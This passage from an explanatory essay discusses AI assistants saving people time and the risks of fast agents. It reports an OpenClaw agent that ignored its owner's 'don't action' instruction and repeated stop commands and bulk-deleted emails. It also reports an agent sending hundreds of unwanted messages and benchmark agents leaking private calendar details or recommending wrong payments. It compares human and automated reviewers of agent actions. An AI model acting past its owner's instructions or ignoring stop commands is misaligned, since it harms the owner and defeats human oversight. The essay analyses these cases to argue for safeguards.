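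The forecasts also varied by forecaster. Japanese men were notably pessimistic, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues connect to how little housework men do in Japan. Working-age men there spend 18% as much time on domestic work as women, compared with 56% in Britain. People who rarely do a job may be poor judges of which parts a machine could do.

### Who gains most from speed

A fast assistant should help most when a person has no spare time or can't easily do the task alone. Someone with limited use of their hands may otherwise have to wait for a carer. If they drop their glasses at noon and the carer comes at six, a robot that takes five minutes to pick them up saves almost six hours of waiting, even though most people could do it in five seconds. The half-wage rule would value each hour saved the same as anyone else's, which seems far too low when the person can't read or see properly in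 the meantime.

Carers also have a strong case, since they often can't choose when to work. A parent with a sick child may value ten minutes at bedtime more than an hour the next morning. But the experts expected care to be harder to automate than housework, so carers would gain mostly by handing over the cooking and cleaning around it. That may not make them happier. In the Kenyan experiment, the mothers in Kibera were extremely short of time, yet a few hours' relief a week made them no happier than cash or nothing did. Three weeks may have been too short to change much, and a machine that helped every day for years could have a larger effect.

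For other people, the gain depends on what else they lose with the chore. Nobody is likely to miss scrubbing the bath, but someone who hands over all their cooking may forget how to cook, and will miss the skill when the robot breaks down.

Rising demands can also use up the time saved. If an AI makes writing an email ten times faster and everyone sends ten times as many, people spend as long writing as before and have ten times as much to read. The extra email may leave everyone worse off, whereas extra laundry at least gives a household cleaner clothes.

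Whether workers keep the time an AI saves depends on how they are paid. A freelancer who charges by the job keeps the saved hour, at least until competitors lower their prices, while an employee paid by the hour usually gets another task. At home no employer claims the time, but members of a household can still divide it unequally. If a robot takes over the vacuuming that one parent did and the other still has to dress a toddler, only the first parent gains free time.

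## When an assistant acts faster than its owner can stop it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her job is to make AI systems do what people want. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", but it began clearing the inbox anyway.

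Yue's screenshot of the chat shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old." Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down all its processes there.

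A language model can only work from a limited amount of text at once. When a session gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her large inbox triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She calls trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake" in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

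This account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, which were also the source for *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) and several other journalists' reports. The size of the loss is unclear. Some reports say that Yue lost her entire inbox, but the agent wrote that it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" (quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). Archived emails still exist, and email services usually keep trashed ones for a few weeks, so the permanent loss may have been small.

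PC Gamer points out that a message containing only the word "stop" would reportedly have ended the run, and that Yue never sent one. But a stop command that depends on exact wording is a poor safeguard, because people who need it are likely to be panicking.

The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, gave the agent access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unwanted messages to random contacts.

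### How much goes wrong before anyone can stop it

The number of harmful actions before someone stops an agent is roughly

H = r × h × t

where r is the number of actions per minute, h is the share of them that are harmful and t is the number of minutes until someone notices and stops the agent. For Yue, t was at least three minutes. It makes sense to count each deleted email as an action, since a single command can delete hundreds.

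Suppose two agents sort an inbox of 1,000 emails, and each wrongly deletes 5% of the emails it handles. The slow one handles ten emails a minute, about as many as a person might, and the fast one handles 1,000 a minute.

| Owner stops the agent after | Wrongly deleted by the slow agent | Wrongly deleted by the fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 1.7 |
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | 25 |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 | 50 |
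| Never | 50 | 50 |

If nobody steps in, both agents make the same 50 mistakes. The fast one does more damage only because its owner has less time to stop it. It finishes in one minute, so an owner who takes three minutes to react prevents nothing. To limit the loss to 1.5 emails, as with the slow agent, the owner would have to stop the fast one within 1.8 seconds. The mind Bostrom describes, which runs 10,000 times faster than a person's, would do about three weeks of human thinking in Yue's three minutes.

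A general AI might make far fewer mistakes. If the fast agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, it would wrongly delete five emails in total. That is much better than the 50 that an owner who isn't watching would lose, but still more than the 1.5 that a watchful owner would lose to the slow, careless agent.

People also tend to supervise faster agents less, because much of the appeal is being able to do something else while the agent works. Someone who checks their phone every half hour will notice a mistake after 15 minutes on average. By then, even the slow agent will have handled 150 emails and wrongly deleted seven or eight of them.

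The formula counts every harmful action equally, although a single wrong payment can matter more than 50 lost newsletters, so it works best for tasks made up of many similar steps.

### Correct work that still does harm

An agent can also cause harm while doing what its owner asked. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 100 personal tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The tasks are based on more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. They take place in simulated workspaces with a median of 188 files, some outdated or contradictory.

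The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions, and recorded 53,100 attempts. One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded most of the attempts, including its own, against a list of criteria. Some criteria covered whether the work was correct, and others whether the agent had avoided a harmful or prohibited step. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

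| Model | Passed every criterion | Broke a safety criterion | Broke one although the work was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| All 12 models | 44.4% | 15.7% | 9.9% |

The last column is a share of the attempts with fully correct work, not of all attempts.

Even the best agents failed more than a third of the time, but many of the failures were minor. In one task, the agent had to find a restaurant that four friends could reach, afford and safely eat at. It chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name the files it had relied on. Without the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rises to 74.7%.

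Other failures would have been harmful in real life. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, 79.5% of attempts failed to make sure that someone would pick up a child from school. An agent that didn't mention the pickup also failed, so the safety score partly measures whether the answer was complete. Koc and colleagues think that six of the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in the tasks chosen for public release also partly measure completeness.

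The clinic task shows most clearly how correct work can be unsafe. A private entry in the owner's calendar helps the agent choose a suitable appointment, but the agent must not reveal the entry in its reply. If the agent offered the right time and explained why, the owner would get the appointment, but the clinic would learn something private. An owner who checked only the time might not notice.

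The agents took a median of 1.3 to 2.9 minutes per attempt, depending on the harness. An agent that took two minutes per task could do 30 tasks an hour, and at GPT-6 Astra's rate it would break a safety criterion in nearly three of them. A person who took 20 minutes per task and broke criteria at the same rate would do so about once every three and a half hours. Koc and colleagues didn't test people, so it is unknown whether people are more careful. An office might have 30 such tasks in an hour, though few households do.

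The grading model also made mistakes. When human graders checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with only ten of the 17 failing verdicts, which suggests that the model was too strict. But they also disagreed with three of the 84 passes. Since about 94% of all safety verdicts were passes, the two kinds of error could roughly cancel out. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* also notes that the researchers didn't test consumer products such as Muse and Dots in their own software. Those products may have safeguards that the tested harnesses lacked, or may do worse.

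Agents that try harder to finish may also break more rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models on office work, and making agents more persistent led to more rule violations in 21 of 24 comparisons.

### Reaching the wrong goal sooner

The agents in the inbox example made scattered mistakes, but an agent that misunderstands its goal can get every step wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to cancel subscriptions they no longer use, and it counts anything they haven't opened for a month as unused, including their home insurance and the online storage for their family photos. The share of its actions that cause harm may have been close to zero for weeks and then suddenly become very large, as happened when Yue moved from the test inbox to the real one.

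A person cancelling the same 12 subscriptions by hand would probably stop at the insurance policy and reconsider. Even a careless human assistant would take long enough for the first cancellation notice to arrive and alert the owner. An agent that cancels all 12 in a minute finishes before the owner has read the first notice. Acting faster leaves both the agent and its owner less time to learn from one step before the next.

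However, faster thinking could prevent such misunderstandings if the agent used the time to check its plan. Within seconds, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could compare each subscription with a year of bank statements and emails, realise that an insurance policy is useful even though nobody "opens" it, and ask about the doubtful ones. Fast thinking is therefore mostly an advantage, and the danger comes from acting fast on a goal that nobody has checked.

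### The crash of May 6, 2010

Stock traders have faced this problem for longer than households have. On May 6, 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to the final report by staff of the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavy trading usually means there are many buyers, but much of it that afternoon came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. As the volume rose, the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

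The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In total, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51. Drum (2010) wrote that such events no longer happened at human speeds.

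Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening. The pause probably helped by giving buyers' orders time to build up again, and it took effect without anyone having to notice the problem. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one event can't prove it. The pause didn't prevent a second crisis, in individual shares, which began at about the same time. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, according to the regulators' final report.

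In June 2010, regulators approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Exchanges have since replaced it with limits on how far a price can move. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded that a five-second trading pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

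A household with one agent is much simpler than a market in which thousands of programs react to each other. But unlike Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw, the exchange's safeguard started automatically and didn't depend on the selling program to obey it.

### Do people read approval requests?

The most common safeguard for AI agents is to have them ask the owner before acting, which only works if the owner reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them, because most of the requests are probably safe.

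According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic had people review an agent's commands, and they caught only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. Even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and as they tired this fell to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

People probably overestimate how carefully they read an assistant's permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of those surveyed believed they read these requests carefully, but one interviewee said there was no way to go through them all.

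Some users stop reviewing an agent's requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and their users' files. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

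This evidence comes mostly from software work. A request such as "Pay $84 to the electricity company?" is easier to understand than a line of code, so people might catch more mistakes at home. But they might also be less attentive, especially if the assistant asks 30 times a day.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those users probably just wanted a different approach, but they had to look at the plan to know that. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 50 requests uses over four minutes and catches very little by the end. Spending that time on one plan would probably be safer.

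### When speed makes things safer

Some safeguards work only because machines are fast. Automatic brakes have to act before the driver could, and a bank that screens card payments for fraud has to decide while the customer is at the till.

A second AI can check an agent's actions in the same way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, according to Hyrax. If a reviewer catches a share c of harmful actions before they happen, the formula becomes

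H = r × h × (1 − c) × t

Suppose the fast agent is about to delete 50 emails by mistake. With the human reviewers' catch rate of 13.6%, about 43 of the deletions would go through, compared with five or six at the automated reviewer's rate.

The automated reviewer would probably do worse on an inbox than this calculation suggests. It can detect a command that would wipe a disk, but it may not have the information to identify which old emails matter to the owner. If an instruction is missing from the agent's summary, a reviewer that uses the same summary won't have it either. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents run with fewer interruptions, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for that alone to explain.

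Owners may also want more say in what the reviewer blocks. One household may be happy for an agent to reorder cat food without asking, while another would want to approve every purchase. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer automated review as the only alternative to constant approval requests, and that users may have little or no control over that review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies a possible solution, in which people without a software background write their own rules in plain language. But a rule written in advance may not fit a later situation.

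### Safeguards that cost little time

Most everyday safeguards take up little of the time that an agent saves. A person who sorts 1,000 emails at ten a minute needs 100 minutes. An agent that needs one minute is 100 times as fast. If the agent first shows its owner a list of planned deletions grouped by sender, and the owner spends three minutes checking it before anything is deleted, the job takes four minutes, which is still 25 times as fast.

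Other safeguards work even if the owner isn't watching:

- Moving emails to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days gives the owner 30 days to notice a mistake instead of three minutes.
- A daily spending limit of $50 caps the day's loss at $50, whether the agent makes one bad purchase or 100.
- A limit of ten messages an hour without approval would have stopped Boyd's agent long before it had sent 500.
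- A stop button that cuts off the agent's access to email would work even if the agent had lost its instructions.

The software around the agent has to enforce these limits. Yue's instruction to wait was only a line in the conversation, so it was lost when the software shortened the text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that OpenClaw also has a separate memory file that survives this shortening. The instruction would have been safer there, but it would still have worked only if the agent followed it.

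Pauses for the owner's approval take longer when the owner is busy, so it makes sense to save them for steps that are hard to reverse, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. Many agents may not pause even then. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* describes a review of 45 agents by the company Decodo. More than half of the agents that could handle multi-step jobs had no documented safeguard before irreversible actions, though some may have undocumented ones.

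None of these measures covers everything. Undo can't erase a private calendar entry from the memory of clinic staff who have seen it. A pause before irreversible steps won't prevent a forgotten school pickup, because the agent takes no step that would trigger the pause. And someone still has to find out what happened after an accident. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, wants companies to make an agent's actions traceable from start to finish. The phrase in the title refers to companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. An owner can't follow hundreds of deletions as they happen, but could search a record of them afterwards.

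How much supervision a task needs depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. Breeanna Whitehead, an AI consultant quoted by Goldman, recommends handing some tasks over completely, giving others a quick review and keeping the rest for people. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that his agent had arranged for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. It settled the time by email and checked the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup. If it had chosen the wrong day, his clothes would have come back a little later, so there was little reason to make it stop and ask.
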